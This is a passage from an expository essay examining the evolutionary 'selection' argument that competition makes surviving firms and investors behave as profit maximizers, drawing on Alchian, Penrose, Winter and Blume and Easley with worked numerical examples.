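Premise 1 is needed because, as Blume and Easley point out, selection cannot favor profit maximizers if no firm maximizes profit. Alchian's conclusion does not need this premise, because the best of the existing firms can still spread. Without premise 2, even that weaker conclusion fails. Suppose every workshop rolls a die each morning to decide how many chairs to make. Those that roll a three do well that day, but they are no more likely than the others to make three chairs the next day, so closing the unlucky workshops would not improve the rest. Friedman says that behavior could be due to random chance, but selection can then work only if a firm sticks to whatever it chose at random.

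His exception for resources from outside belongs to premise 3. A five-chair workshop loses 30 dollars a day at a price of 40, or 9,000 dollars over 300 working days, and an owner with another income could cover that for years. The exception also covers any firm that borrows or sells shares, since that money comes from outside. According to Blume and Easley, losses can force a firm out when it uses up its retained earnings or when investors refuse to give it more money. Outside capital speeds up selection if investors can tell which firms will be profitable, but otherwise it may keep the wrong firms alive and help them grow.

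Premise 4 concerns changes that selection itself causes. Suppose most shops in a town offer expensive personal service and a few are cheap and basic. The cheap shops prosper and multiply until they compete mainly with one another, and by then the few remaining shops with good service may earn more. If so, neither kind of shop is always the most profitable, because profits depend on how common each kind is.

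Even if one way of running a firm always has the highest expected profit, the firms that follow it may not last. For example, an owner with reserves of $30,000 who chose the new chair design would have an even chance of losing $40,000 and closing, whereas the plain chair never loses money. Premise 5 rules out such cases.

Premise 6 is about speed. *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (2007), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets, objects to Friedman's version on the ground that we know little about whether selection is fast and precise enough to make surviving firms even approximately efficient. Some arithmetic suggests the objection is serious. Suppose maximizers start with 1 percent of an industry's sales and their sales grow 5 percent a year relative to everyone else's. After *t* years, the ratio of their sales to the others' is (1/99) × 1.05^*t*, so they need about 94 years to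 reach half the market. With a growth advantage of 20 percent, they would need about 25 years. Imitation could shorten these times considerably.

### Maximizing firms and maximizing markets

Blume and Easley distinguish the claim that surviving firms are maximizers from the claim that the whole market behaves as if all its firms were maximizers. People often draw both conclusions from the selection argument, but either can be true without the other.

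Suppose that 100 workshops sell chairs at 46 dollars each, and that each workshop would earn the most profit by making three a day. Half make two and half make four, so none maximizes its profit. Together they make 300 chairs a day, the same number they would make if they all maximized profit. An economist who assumed that they did would predict total output correctly, but would be wrong about every workshop's output and would put their combined costs at 12,000 dollars a day instead of the actual 12,500.

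Suppose that 100 firms enter an industry every year. Ten of them are maximizers and last ten years, while the other 90 close after two. Every firm more than two years old is a maximizer. Yet at any time the industry contains 100 maximizers and 180 other firms, so almost two thirds of the firms setting prices and hiring workers are not maximizing. The economist Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that economists should model the selection process itself instead of citing it to defend the assumption of maximization.

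Friedman stated his hypothesis about individual firms, but he mostly used it to predict how markets would respond to some change. Examples are his analysis of the cigarette tax and his prediction that employers' prejudices would not affect discrimination in competitive industries. These predictions require only the conclusion about markets, but someone who wants to know whether a particular firm could earn more by acting differently needs the conclusion about firms.

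### Which business decisions resemble billiard shots

An expert billiard player has taken many thousands of shots on nearly identical tables and has seen the result of each within seconds. The same physical laws apply every time. Players who do not improve lose matches and do not become known as experts. So we have good reason to expect near-perfect shots from an expert before we watch one play. We would have no such reason with someone picked at random from everyone who plays, and an industry always includes some beginners.

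Some business decisions, like billiard shots, give quick and frequent results. A baker decides every morning how many loaves to bake and knows by evening how many are left. Suppose that baking 200 loaves earns an average of 20 dollars a day more than baking 250, and that daily profit varies by about 50 dollars around its average for other reasons. If the baker tries each number for 50 days and compares the average profits, the typical error in the measured difference is 10 dollars, half the true gap. A careful baker could therefore find the better number in a few months without having heard of marginal cost. Restocking shelves and setting the daily price of gasoline also give quick and frequent results, although a gas station's rivals, unlike billiard balls, may respond to its price.

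Companies have far fewer chances to learn from decisions such as building a steel mill, merging with a competitor or adopting a new technology. If a steel company chooses a site once every 20 years, and its results are as noisy as the baker's, it would need 2,000 years to make the same 100 trials. By then its early results would be useless for judging the current market. It can learn from other companies, but their sites differ from its own in many ways, and they may have succeeded because demand happened to rise.

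The analogy also makes expertise sound closer to perfection than it has to be. A player becomes a champion by beating the other players, as in Alchian's race, which doesn't require always choosing the best possible shot. Practice may close most of the gap between a company's daily decisions and the best ones, but it cannot do this for a decision the company makes once in a generation. For those rare decisions, the case for treating the company as a maximizer depends mostly on the failure of companies that chose badly. These failures can improve later choices only if the surviving companies keep whatever led them to choose well, or if others copy it.

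## Whether firms inherit behavior as organisms do

Natural selection in biology requires that individuals differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. If plants with deep roots survive droughts but their seedlings have roots of random depth, droughts will kill many plants every year without making deep roots more common from one generation to the next.

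Firms clearly vary, and their growth and closure are a reasonable counterpart to differential reproduction. Inheritance is harder to match, because most firms have no parent firm and none has genes. The selection argument relies on two substitutes. The first is that a firm keeps behaving as it did before. This can be enough by itself, because a firm, unlike a plant, can live indefinitely and grow to a thousand times its original size. The second is that other firms copy it, which is what Alchian had in mind. In a line that Levallois quotes, he listed "imitation, innovation, and positive profits" as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

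### Penrose's objections

Edith Penrose attacked this comparison in "Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm" (1952). According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she accepted analogies that only make a dull analysis more vivid. But she held that if an analogy is supposed to explain something, there must be some reason to believe that the two processes have enough in common. She thought Alchian's analogy was meant to explain and failed this test because people in firms act on purpose.

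Her most damaging objection was that, without human motives, competition that eliminates all but the best adapted "cannot be assumed". Plants compete without any motive because they produce far more seeds than the soil can support, but workshops multiply only if somebody decides to open another one. In the chair example, the price falls from 50 dollars to 40 only because people notice the profit and start making chairs. If nobody cared about profit, the price might stay at 50, and the five-chair workshops would survive.

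A defender of selection can answer this in two ways. One is to assume, as Luo's model does, that a new firm enters in every period whether or not there is profit to earn. This guarantees competition but does not explain it. The other is to assume that people pursue profit, as Alchian did in the second half of his article. This brings back the motive he had removed, but only in a weak form, because someone who opens a workshop when the neighbors seem to be doing well adds to the competition without needing to know what marginal cost is.

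Penrose also argued that firms can change their environment rather than take it as given. A plant cannot move a building that blocks its light, but a firm worried about the future can sign long contracts, advertise, buy a rival or lobby for a tariff. In passages that Tokumaru quotes in *Innovation and Organization*, she argued that anyone predicting which firms will survive a change must account for all the reactions to it, and that economists know very little about the later reactions.

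In Alchian's wage example, these reactions can reverse which firms have lower costs. After the wage increase, a labor-heavy firm with 5 machines spends 1,600 dollars a day and a machine-heavy firm with 10 spends 1,520, so the machine-heavy firms should spread. But if their growth raises the daily cost of a machine from 80 dollars to 100, the labor-heavy firm spends 1,700 dollars and the machine-heavy firm 1,720. Economists could still predict which firms have the advantage here by estimating whether a machine will cost more than 96 dollars a day, which is ordinary work on supply and demand. Penrose therefore went too far in concluding that they could not predict the survivors at all. Her objection is stronger when firms respond by lobbying or merging, because economists have no comparable method for predicting that.

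She also had a political worry, which Levallois says later readers consistently ignored. She thought biological language gave the growth of firms an air of "naturalness" and diverted attention from ethics and public policy. In a footnote, she quoted John D. Rockefeller comparing the growth of a large business to a prize rose that a gardener produces by sacrificing the early buds around it. She acknowledged that Alchian had tried to avoid such value judgments. Her objection shows why "fit" is a misleading word for a surviving firm, since laws and taxes help determine which firms survive and people can change them, but it does not show that selection among firms fails to occur.

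### The exchange of 1953

Alchian replied that criticisms of the biological analogy were "irrelevant to the theory". He said an earlier draft had contained no biology, and he had added some because readers thought it would help. In Penrose's terms, he was claiming that the analogy only made the analysis more vivid. Penrose published a rejoinder the same year. Levallois thinks Alchian's reply may well have been an easy way to avoid her criticisms. Yet at a conference decades later, Alchian described his article as a simple application of "the well-known evolutionary theory" to the quarrel between Lester and Machlup.

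Alchian was right that his argument does not depend on genes, since the wage example works without them. But it does require firms to keep their characteristics, which the workshops that rolled a die every morning did not do. Tokumaru thinks that this requirement underlies Penrose's attack on random behavior, and that her criticism heavily influenced Winter, who made the requirement explicit. In a later paper, Winter wrote that without a causal link between one generation's characteristics and the next's, "there could be no natural selection and no evolution".

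Penrose had the better case on motives, at least against the part of Alchian's article in which firms behave at random. The philosopher Maurice Lagueux later supported her, arguing that social scientists who stopped analyzing people's intentions would give up their reason for existing. But people can seek profit without finding the largest profit available, and without having intended the practices that made them successful. Penrose objected to treating innovations as chance mutations, because people innovate on purpose. However, Tokumaru cites a study in which Takahiro Fujimoto explained the development of Toyota's production system partly through unintended events.

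Penrose became less hostile to evolutionary explanations. In 1955, she proposed a theory in which firms have an inherent tendency to grow, as in the biological theories, but their growth depends on the businessman's search for profits. Forty years later, she praised the spread of evolutionary thinking in economics, and she told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion.

### Winter's distinction between actions and rules

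If firms do keep their characteristics, the next question is which ones. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, distinguished a firm's actions from the rules that help to produce them, such as rules for setting prices or deciding how much to invest. Making three chairs today is an action. The firm's decision rule also covers what it would do if wood became expensive or the price of chairs doubled. A firm's profit depends only on what it did in the conditions that occurred, but to be a maximizer it must have a rule that would give the most profitable action in other conditions too.

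Suppose two workshops have the costs given earlier. The first keeps adding chairs until the next one would cost more to make than it sells for. The second makes three chairs a day because the owner's father did. The table shows what happens to them when the price changes, and when the fixed daily cost of premises, tools and the owner's money and time also changes.

| Price of a chair | Fixed daily cost | First workshop (compares price and cost) | Second workshop (always makes three) |
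|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $30 | 3 chairs, profit 0 | 3 chairs, profit 0 |
| $55 | $30 | 4 chairs, profit $50 | 3 chairs, profit $45 |
| $55 | $80 | 4 chairs, profit 0 | 3 chairs, loss $5 |

At 40 dollars, both workshops take the most profitable action and break even. Competition cannot remove the second, because its rule has not cost it any money. The two workshops make the same number of chairs at any price from 40 dollars up to just under 50, so neither would gain on the other however long the price stayed in that range.

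The second row shows the situation soon after demand rises, before newcomers have brought the price down. The second workshop misses some profit but still earns 45 dollars a day and can expand. Its habit threatens its survival only in the last row, where high fixed costs have become permanent and competition has again reduced the first workshop's profit to zero. With 3,000 dollars in reserve, the second workshop could last another 600 working days.

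Now suppose the trade has 50 workshops of each kind, which together make 300 chairs a day at a price of 40 dollars. An economist who assumes that all of them maximize profit predicts this output exactly. If the price rises to 55 dollars, the economist predicts 400 chairs, but the workshops make only 350, so the predicted increase is twice the actual one. This error matters for Friedman's use of selection because he, like Machlup, wanted the theory mainly for predicting responses to change. Winter (2016) complained in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that economists still count predictions as successes for the standard theory when rival theories predict the same thing. The correct prediction at 40 dollars would be an example.

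The objection is weaker in a market where conditions have varied widely. Gasoline stations that have been through many rises and falls in wholesale prices have used their pricing rules at many price levels. If a station that reacted badly would probably have closed, economists have some reason to expect the survivors to react sensibly. This reasoning applies only within the range of conditions the stations have already faced, so economists can't rely on it to predict how they would react to a new kind of tax or a price three times higher than ever before.

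### Growth and new entrants in Winter's model

Winter also built a formal model of selection. In Tokumaru's account of it, firms follow different rules for choosing output and price, and some of the rules maximize profit. Firms that earn a profit reinvest it and grow, firms that lose money shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. The industry stops changing when every remaining firm earns zero profit, which Winter called a selection equilibrium. In Tokumaru's illustration, three rules survive. Only one maximizes profit in general, but the other two yield equally profitable actions at the equilibrium price.

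Even the weaker result, that surviving firms take profitable actions, holds only if more profitable firms grow faster. Suppose the price is 55 dollars and the fixed cost is still 30. The owner of the first workshop reinvests 10 of its 50 dollars of daily profit and spends the rest on the family, while the owner of the second reinvests all 45. The less profitable workshop then grows faster. Maximizing profit does not help a rule spread unless the owners who follow it also reinvest the profit.

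New firms can bring back fixed habits that selection has removed. Suppose high fixed costs have driven out the workshops that always made three chairs a day, and all the survivors compare price and cost, as the first workshop does, and make four. A newcomer can count the chairs leaving their workshops each day but cannot see how the owners chose that number. If the newcomer decides to make four a day permanently, the old habit has returned with a different number, but the business will do as well as any other until conditions change. So the longer conditions stay the same, the more firms with fixed habits an industry may accumulate, even if a past crisis had eliminated them.

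Winter wrote in 2016 that his earlier models had shown that Friedman's conclusion depended on assumptions about several key issues Friedman had not mentioned. He still thought economists could sometimes treat firms as profit maximizers, and he wanted a theory of the firm that would help them judge when this is a reasonable working assumption.

In *Optimisation and Evolution*, Hodgson (1994) reexamined Winter's conditions in light of newer evolutionary theory. He also argued that the meaning of maximizing behavior in an evolutionary setting is neither obvious nor straightforward. For instance, which firm maximizes profit can depend on the period over which profit is counted. Suppose one bakery spends 5,000 dollars a year maintaining its oven, while another spends nothing but must buy a new one for 30,000 dollars at the end of the fourth year. The second bakery is 15,000 dollars ahead after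 three years and 10,000 behind after four. An economist can choose a period and then say which bakery maximizes profit. But if a slump in the third year closes whichever bakery has less cash, the survivor is the one that would have earned less over four years.

### Satisficing firms and the innovating remnant

In the Oxford interviews, about half of the firms that accepted the full-cost principle followed it only in normal times. This suggests that many firms abandon a rule when conditions become unusual. A bad rule is also most likely to cause losses in those conditions, so firms may often change it before it puts them out of business.

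Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, made this behavior part of the explanation. Satisficing means accepting a result that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A satisficing firm keeps its rule as long as profit is satisfactory and looks for another when it is not. In this setting, selection can act before bad firms close, because losses can also make them change their rules.

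This alone does not take an industry to the most profitable behavior. Suppose every workshop makes four chairs a day and competition has lowered the price to 42.50 dollars, where they all break even. If breaking even satisfies the owners, none of them will try anything else and the price will stay there. The innovating remnant consists of firms that keep trying new rules even when business is satisfactory. One of them might try making three chairs, earn 7.50 dollars a day and expand. Its expansion would lower the price until the four-chair workshops lost money and began to search too. At 40 dollars, workshops that make two or three chairs break even, and no other output is more profitable. Winter proved a theorem connecting a selection model of this kind with the textbook competitive equilibrium.

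In the chair example, the result depends on several conditions. The most profitable output must be one that firms might try, and it must stay the same while they search. Some firms must keep trying alternatives after others have stopped, and firms must keep a successful rule once they find it. They must also be able to afford failed experiments. At a price of 42.50 dollars, a workshop that spent one day each making one, two, three and five chairs would lose a total of 12.50 dollars, which it could recover in two days by making three chairs a day. A company that experimented with the location of steel mills might go bankrupt before it found a good location.

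Winter's model therefore supports the selection argument better than Friedman did, but only for an industry that has had time to settle. The workshops that end up making three chairs have found the right number for a price of 40 dollars. If the price rises to 55, the ones still earning a satisfactory profit have no reason to look for the new best output, so their immediate response can again be half or less of what an economist would predict.

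### How accurate copying has to be

Jack Vromen and other philosophers have examined the selection argument. Levallois notes that they usually start with Alchian and treat Penrose as his opponent. Imitation can replace inheritance only if firms copy behavior accurately enough, and the arithmetic of inheritance suggests how accurate the copying must be.

Suppose that in each round new firms copy existing ones and then replace them, and that a firm with a better rule attracts 20 percent more imitators than an ordinary firm. An imitator who makes a mistake ends up with an ordinary firm, and nobody discovers the better rule independently. Let *q* be the proportion of imitators who copy the better rule correctly and *x* the share of firms that follow it. For each imitator that an ordinary firm attracts, a firm with the better rule attracts 1.2, of whom 1.2*q* copy it correctly, and the average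 firm attracts 1 + 0.2*x*. The share stops changing when 1.2*q* = 1 + 0.2*x*, so *x* = 6*q* − 5.

| Imitators who copy the better rule correctly | Long-run share of firms with that rule |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 98% | 88% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 83% or fewer | 0 |

If one imitator in ten makes a mistake, the better rule never spreads to most firms, however long selection continues. If one in five does, the rule disappears even though it is more profitable. A rule with a larger advantage can survive more mistakes. If the better firms attracted twice as many imitators as the others, the rule would persist as long as more than half of the imitators copied it correctly.

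These requirements are hard to meet for any practice with many parts. If a production method has ten parts that must all be right, and imitators get each part right 98 percent of the time, only about 82 percent will copy the whole method correctly, which is too few to preserve a method with a 20 percent advantage. The same arithmetic applies inside a firm when the person who understands a rule retires and a successor has to learn it.

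Real imitators can do better than this by correcting their mistakes. A newcomer who has copied the wrong number of chairs can try other numbers and keep the best one, as Winter's satisficing firms do. Imitation then only has to give the newcomer a good starting point. But the result depends on how well firms can learn from experience, and companies that build steel mills have little chance to do that. Learning can also make later changes harder. The editorial *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a "competency trap", in which skills acquired under old conditions are especially unsuitable for new ones.

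A successful firm that opens branches under its own management can probably copy its practices more accurately than an outsider could, but it may copy its bad habits too. The same editorial mentions the idea from evolutionary theory that harmful traits can "hitchhike" alongside favorable ones. Suppose a contract saves a workshop 10 dollars on the wood for each chair. At a price of 40 dollars, the workshop earns 20 dollars a day making five chairs, while its rivals at best break even. It would earn 30 dollars by making three, but its founder has always made five. If it uses the profit to open ten branches and runs them the same way, the number of workshops making too many chairs will rise from one to eleven.

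## Selection when prices and capital markets respond

A workshop that opens ten branches sells more chairs and buys more wood, so chairs become cheaper and wood more expensive for everyone in the trade. Selection therefore changes the prices at which firms compete. Friedman described what happens to firms that maximize returns and to firms that don't, but not how the growth of the maximizers affects prices.

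Koopmans argued in *Three Essays on the State of Economic Science* (1957) that the penalty for departing from profit maximization implies maximization only "in certain circumstances", and he therefore called for modeling the selection process itself. Blume and Easley (2002) quote this argument in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*.

Assuming maximization and modeling selection can lead to different predictions. Suppose chairs sell for 40 dollars and a town gives every existing workshop a grant of 30 dollars a day. An economist who assumes maximization predicts that these workshops will make as many chairs as before, because the grant does not depend on output. An economist who models selection predicts that the grant will keep a workshop making five chairs open, because it covers the 30 dollars a day the workshop loses at that price.

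### Firms that grow from retained earnings

Blume and Easley did what Koopmans had asked for. In the first version of their model, workers own the inputs, such as labor, and sell them every year. Each capitalist owns one firm, which buys inputs this year and sells what it makes from them next year. Nobody can lend money or invest in someone else's firm, so each firm pays for its inputs from retained earnings. The owner spends part of the firm's revenue and reinvests the rest. Prices adjust every year until supply equals demand, and everyone foresees them correctly. Nothing in the model is random, so no firm goes bankrupt through bad luck.

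A profit maximizer gets the most revenue it can from the money it has, while other firms may get less. Owners also differ in patience, which economists measure with a discount factor. An owner with a discount factor of 0.95 values satisfaction a year from now at 95 percent of the same satisfaction today.

The main result, Theorem 3.1, concerns any two owners, *h* and *k*. Let β stand for an owner's discount factor and *R*ₜ for the marginal return on investment in year *t*, meaning next year's revenue from investing one more dollar. A marginal return of 1.10 means that the last dollar invested brings in $1.10. For each year, divide *k*'s discount factor times marginal return by *h*'s, then multiply the results for all years up to *T*:

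(β_*k* *R*₁^*k* / β_*h* *R*₁^*h*) × (β_*k* *R*₂^*k* / β_*h* *R*₂^*h*) × … × (β_*k* *R*_*T*^*k* / β_*h* *R*_*T*^*h*)

If this product approaches zero as *T* grows, *k*'s consumption and *k*'s share of all retained earnings approach zero too.

In the proof, each owner divides revenue between spending and investment, and invests until the last dollar is worth the same either way. The value of spending another dollar this year therefore equals β*R* times the value of spending another dollar next year. If β*R* is persistently higher for *h* than for *k*, the value of an extra dollar to *k* grows without limit relative to its value to *h*. An extra dollar is worth more to a person who consumes less. Since the economy's resources are limited, *h*'s consumption cannot grow without limit, so *k*'s must shrink toward zero. *k* chooses this path because *k* prefers to spend more now and have a smaller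 firm later.

A maximizer will drive out a non-maximizer if several further conditions hold. The two owners must be equally patient. The non-maximizer must not earn more on each additional dollar than on the last; otherwise its marginal return could be high even if its average return was low. Given the same funds and prices, the maximizer must never do worse, and it must do better by at least some fixed percentage infinitely often. If the non-maximizer instead makes mistakes for ten years and then stops, it ends up smaller but need not disappear.

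The two firms can be in different industries, because a firm's survival depends on its rate of return. But returns also depend on prices. If a badly run firm is the only maker of something people need, its product becomes more expensive as the firm shrinks, and the higher price keeps it in business. Enke's exclusion of isolated monopolies was therefore necessary even in a model where firms compete for inputs across the whole economy.

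### Patient owners and the speed of selection

The theorem qualifies the premise that profit determines which firms grow, because an owner can make up for a lower return by being more patient. For example, if owners have logarithmic utility, meaning that doubling their consumption always adds the same amount of satisfaction, they reinvest a fraction β of their revenue every year, whatever return they earn. This fraction is higher for more patient owners. If each dollar invested also brings in a fixed *R* dollars of revenue a year, whatever the firm's size, the firm's funds multiply by β*R* a year.

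Suppose owner A has a discount factor of 0.95 and a gross return of 1.10, while owner B has a discount factor of 0.97 and a gross return of 1.08. Each starts with 100 dollars. After a year, A receives 110 dollars, spends 5.50 and reinvests 104.50. B receives 108, spends 3.24 and reinvests 104.76. B's firm gains share even though it is less profitable, and it would do so even if A managed its firm perfectly and B managed its firm carelessly. But B's funds would take about 280 years to double relative to A's.

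If both owners have the same discount factor, A's firm gains instead, but still slowly. The ratio of B's funds to A's falls by 1.8 percent a year and halves in about 38 years. If the firms start with equal funds, B's share of the total takes about 250 years to fall to 1 percent. The next table compares firms that earn different returns with A's firm, which earns 10 percent.

| Return of the less profitable firm | Years for its funds to halve relative to A's, with equal patience | Share of revenue its owner must reinvest to keep pace with A |
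|---|---|---|
| 9% | 76 | 95.9% |
| 8% | 38 | 96.8% |
| 5% | 15 | 99.5% |
| 0% | 7 | More than it earns |

Selection through retained earnings thus shrinks very inefficient firms fairly quickly but takes generations to shrink slightly inefficient ones by much. Taxes, technology and customers' tastes can change many times in 38 years. This matters less to economists who need only approximate predictions, because a firm that earns 9 percent may respond to a tax in much the same way as one that earns 10.

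The fixed returns simplify the arithmetic, but they remove the effect Blume and Easley most wanted to study. As A's firm grows, it will usually have to pay more for inputs or accept lower prices for its products.

### Cycles among profit maximizers

Suppose all owners are equally patient and at least one maximizer uses each available technology. Blume and Easley proved that if selection then reaches a steady state in which firms using every technology are active, the outcome is the same as in a competitive equilibrium. In that case, an economist could follow Enke and predict aggregate results as if every firm maximized profit, but selection does not always reach a steady state.

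One of the paper's examples has two goods, *x* and *y*, which we can think of as tables and chairs that people mostly want together. From one unit of labor, firm 1 makes 1 table and 0.1 chairs, and firm 2 makes 0.001 tables and 1 chair. Both firms maximize profit. The price of a table divided by the price of a chair is (tables/chairs)^(*r* − 1), where *r* is a number below 1 that describes buyers' tastes. If *r* is −2, the exponent is −3, so making 1 percent more tables per chair lowers the relative price of tables by about 3 percent.

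When firm 1 has too much capital, it produces so many tables that their price collapses and the firm loses money. Its funds shrink, so tables become scarce the next year and their price rises sharply. Firm 1 then makes a large profit and expands too far again. If *r* is above −1.49, these swings die out. If *r* is between −1.49 and −2.22, the market alternates forever between two states. As *r* falls further, the cycle takes four years to repeat, then eight, and eventually the market becomes chaotic.

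When *r* is −2, the paper's equations imply that firm 1 has about 54 percent of the capital in the competitive equilibrium. But unless the market starts exactly there, the firm's share eventually alternates between about 36 and 79 percent. An economist who assumed that maximizing firms had reached equilibrium would be wrong about output and prices every year.

The owners foresee these losses but cannot avoid them by investing in the other firm. Because their utility is logarithmic, they reinvest the same fraction of revenue in good and bad years.

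The cycle also changes which firms selection favors. A small newcomer might make 0.3 tables and 0.7 chairs from a unit of labor. Firms 1 and 2 could split the same labor 30 to 70 and make slightly more than 0.3 tables and 0.73 chairs, so the newcomer would close in the competitive equilibrium. The table below shows how each firm's share of capital would change during the two-year cycle, while the newcomer is still too small to affect prices.

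| | Year when tables are scarce | Year when chairs are scarce | Both years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | × 2.20 | × 0.45 | × 1.00 |
| Firm 2 | × 0.33 | × 3.05 | × 1.00 |
| Newcomer | × 0.88 | × 2.18 | × 1.92 |

The newcomer nearly doubles its share every two years because it always has some of the scarce good to sell. It loses a little in one year and gains a lot in the next, while each specialist loses more than half its share in its bad year.

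The results are even worse in Blume and Easley's second example, which has four firms. Two are efficient, and a suitable combination of them could outproduce the other two, which are inefficient. When *r* falls below about −1.78, one inefficient firm survives. Below about −7.6, both efficient firms disappear and only the inefficient ones remain. In a related simulation, an entrepreneur brings the technology of one efficient firm into an economy that contains only the two inefficient firms. The entrepreneur starts with a third of the economy's capital and loses everything. If the two efficient firms merged, the merged firm could divide its capital correctly between the two technologies and drive out the inefficient ones.

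These cases violate the premise that the same behavior stays the most profitable as the market changes. Blume and Easley credit Richard Nelson and Winter with recognizing this problem in 1982, although Nelson and Winter did not work out its consequences for an economy in which all prices respond. Imitation and experimentation would not solve it, because both firms in the first example already maximize profit. They lack a way to move capital to where it will earn the most.

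The examples depend on extreme conditions. Buyers can hardly substitute one good for the other, and with *r* at −2 the relative price of a table changes more than a hundredfold from one year to the next. Nobody can store tables in a glut and sell them in a shortage. The model proves that selecting for maximizers does not guarantee market equilibrium, but it does not show how often real markets fail in this way.

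### Outside capital and mistaken investors

Lenders and investors could stop such cycles, since anyone who foresaw a loss in tables would put money into chairs instead. They could also fund a profitable firm, so that it would not need decades to grow from its own earnings, and stop funding an unprofitable one at once.

In the second version of their model, Blume and Easley let people lend to each other and invest in any firm. If everyone forecasts correctly, all investment goes to the firms with the highest return, and the economy is in competitive equilibrium from the start. Firms that don't maximize profit never receive money, so they never operate. Blume and Easley thought this gave the selection argument little support, because the market does not select anything after the first day. The result depends on assuming that investors already know which firms are best, which is at least as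 demanding as assuming that managers know how to maximize profit.

If investors make mistakes, firms that don't maximize profits can raise money, and they last as long as somebody keeps funding them. Their survival then depends on whether the mistaken investors go broke. In one example, an investor who puts everything into non-maximizing firms competes with an investor who always forecasts correctly, and both save at the same rate. The accurate investor earns more, so the other's share of investment approaches zero and the non-maximizing firms close.

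But an investor who is "always" accurate has to predict returns correctly whatever the other investor does. If the mistaken investor moves all of his money to a different firm every thirteenth year, for example, the accurate investor has to know this and move exactly enough money the other way. Blume and Easley thought it unreasonable to assume that markets contain such investors.

They therefore tried a less demanding kind of accuracy, in which an investor expects the prices that would prevail if everyone forecast correctly. They added a third technology to the economy of tables and chairs, one that produces only 80 percent as much as firm 2's from the same labor. A mistaken investor always puts 87.5 percent of his savings into firm 1 and the rest into the wasteful firm that uses this technology. The other investor expects firms 1 and 2 to earn the same return and divides her money between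 them by a fixed formula. If she starts with more than about 99.94 percent of the wealth, she eventually gets all of it. Otherwise, her share can end up fluctuating between about 38 and 71 percent while the mistaken investor keeps funding the wasteful firm indefinitely.

The mistaken investor does well because the other investor puts too little into firm 1. Tables are then scarce, so firm 1 earns more than firm 2, and the mistaken investor happens to have most of his money there. His profit from firm 1 more than covers his losses on the wasteful firm.

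This outcome depends on the formula Blume and Easley chose for the second investor. They noted that other formulas of the same type let her take over from any starting point. So mistaken investors can keep bad firms alive even when another investor expects the right equilibrium prices, but whether they do depends on how she invests while prices are still wrong.

Real investors also have trouble recognizing which firms or strategies are better. Suppose one investment fund earns an average of 2 percentage points a year more than another, but the difference varies by about 10 points from year to year. After 25 years, the typical error in the measured difference is still 2 points, as large as the advantage. After 100 years, it is still 1 point. Investors who move their money after two or three good years are therefore mostly rewarding luck.

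*The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) describes efficient markets theory as an attempt to skip the evolutionary process and go directly to its end, where competition has reduced the profits of well-developed strategies to low levels. It objects that this process does not seem to be quick, and that marketing and psychological appeal help determine which financial strategies spread. For example, a fund with persuasive salespeople can attract money that a more profitable fund does not get.

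### Which investors survive

In the 1960s, Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner applied the selection argument to investors. Cootner reasoned that investors who consistently forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would increasingly influence prices.

Alvaro Sandroni confirmed a version of this in 2000, and Blume and Easley extended it in 2006. Both results concern complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event. If all investors are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only investors with correct beliefs survive in the long run. How much they dislike risk doesn't matter as long as the economy's total resources neither grow without limit nor shrink to nothing.

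*Market Selection with an Endogenous State* (Norman, 2020) gives a formula for the speed of this process when investors have logarithmic utility and equal patience. Each investor's share of consumption is multiplied by the probability she gave to what happened and divided by the average probability investors gave it, weighted by their shares.

Suppose each year has a 60 percent chance of being wet. Investor C believes this, while investor D thinks wet and dry years are equally likely. The ratio of D's share to C's is multiplied by 0.5/0.6 after a wet year and by 0.5/0.4 after a dry one. Six wet years and four dry ones reduce the ratio by 18 percent, and it halves about every 34 years on average. So the market removes this fairly bad forecaster barely faster than it removed owner B's firm when both owners were equally patient.

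Patience can also offset bad forecasts. If C has a discount factor of 0.95 and D has one of 0.97, D's extra saving slightly more than makes up for its forecasting mistake, so D eventually holds almost all the wealth.

In the very long run, selection in complete markets can be stricter than Enke's phrase "almost or completely" suggests. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) studies investors who learn by limiting their regret, which is how far they fall short of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. An investor's average regret can shrink toward zero while competitors still drive that investor out of the market. For example, suppose an investor has 1/*T* times the wealth of the best competitor after *T* years. After 1,000 years, the investor has a thousandth of the competitor's wealth, despite falling behind by an average of only 0.7 percent a year.

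Markets are less reliable at weeding out investors with mistaken beliefs when people cannot trade claims on every event. In Blume and Easley's 2006 analysis, irrationally optimistic investors can bid up the price of an asset so far that well-informed investors spend more now and save less. Saving less is sensible at those prices, but it makes the well-informed investors poorer over time, and they can disappear while the optimists survive. This matters for firms because a company whose investors are too optimistic can raise capital cheaply for as long as their optimism lasts.

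Which beliefs are correct may also depend on who has more wealth. In an example of Norman's, two investors disagree about which of two states is more likely each year. One gives the first state a probability of 60 percent, and the other gives the second state 60 percent. Whichever state the average belief favors actually has a 60 percent chance of occurring, so the richer investor is right and is likely to pull further ahead. A few lucky early years can decide which belief wins. Something similar could happen with firms if lenders' confidence in a company let it borrow cheaply enough to succeed.

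In other recent models, too, no single way of thinking always wins. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), whether traders who reason imperfectly survive depends on how each type of trader affects the other's returns and on the difference in the frictions they face. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (2025) examines investors who interpret the same news differently and are more likely to leave the market if they predict a company's performance worse than their peers. Investors who tend to form extreme beliefs do better when there is little uncertainty, and those with milder beliefs do better when there is a lot. If a company succeeds 95 percent of the time, for example, an investor who is certain of success will usually be closer to the outcome than one who puts the chance at 70 percent. If it succeeds only half the time, the certain investor will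 be completely wrong half the time.

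## Survival and expected profit when firms can go bankrupt

Blume and Easley's retained-earnings theorem does not include luck, but real profits vary, and a firm with a high average profit can run out of money before its good years come. Under premise 5 of the selection argument, survival depends on expected profit alone. Whether that is true depends on how much risk firms take and how much money they keep in reserve.

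### The chance of running out of money

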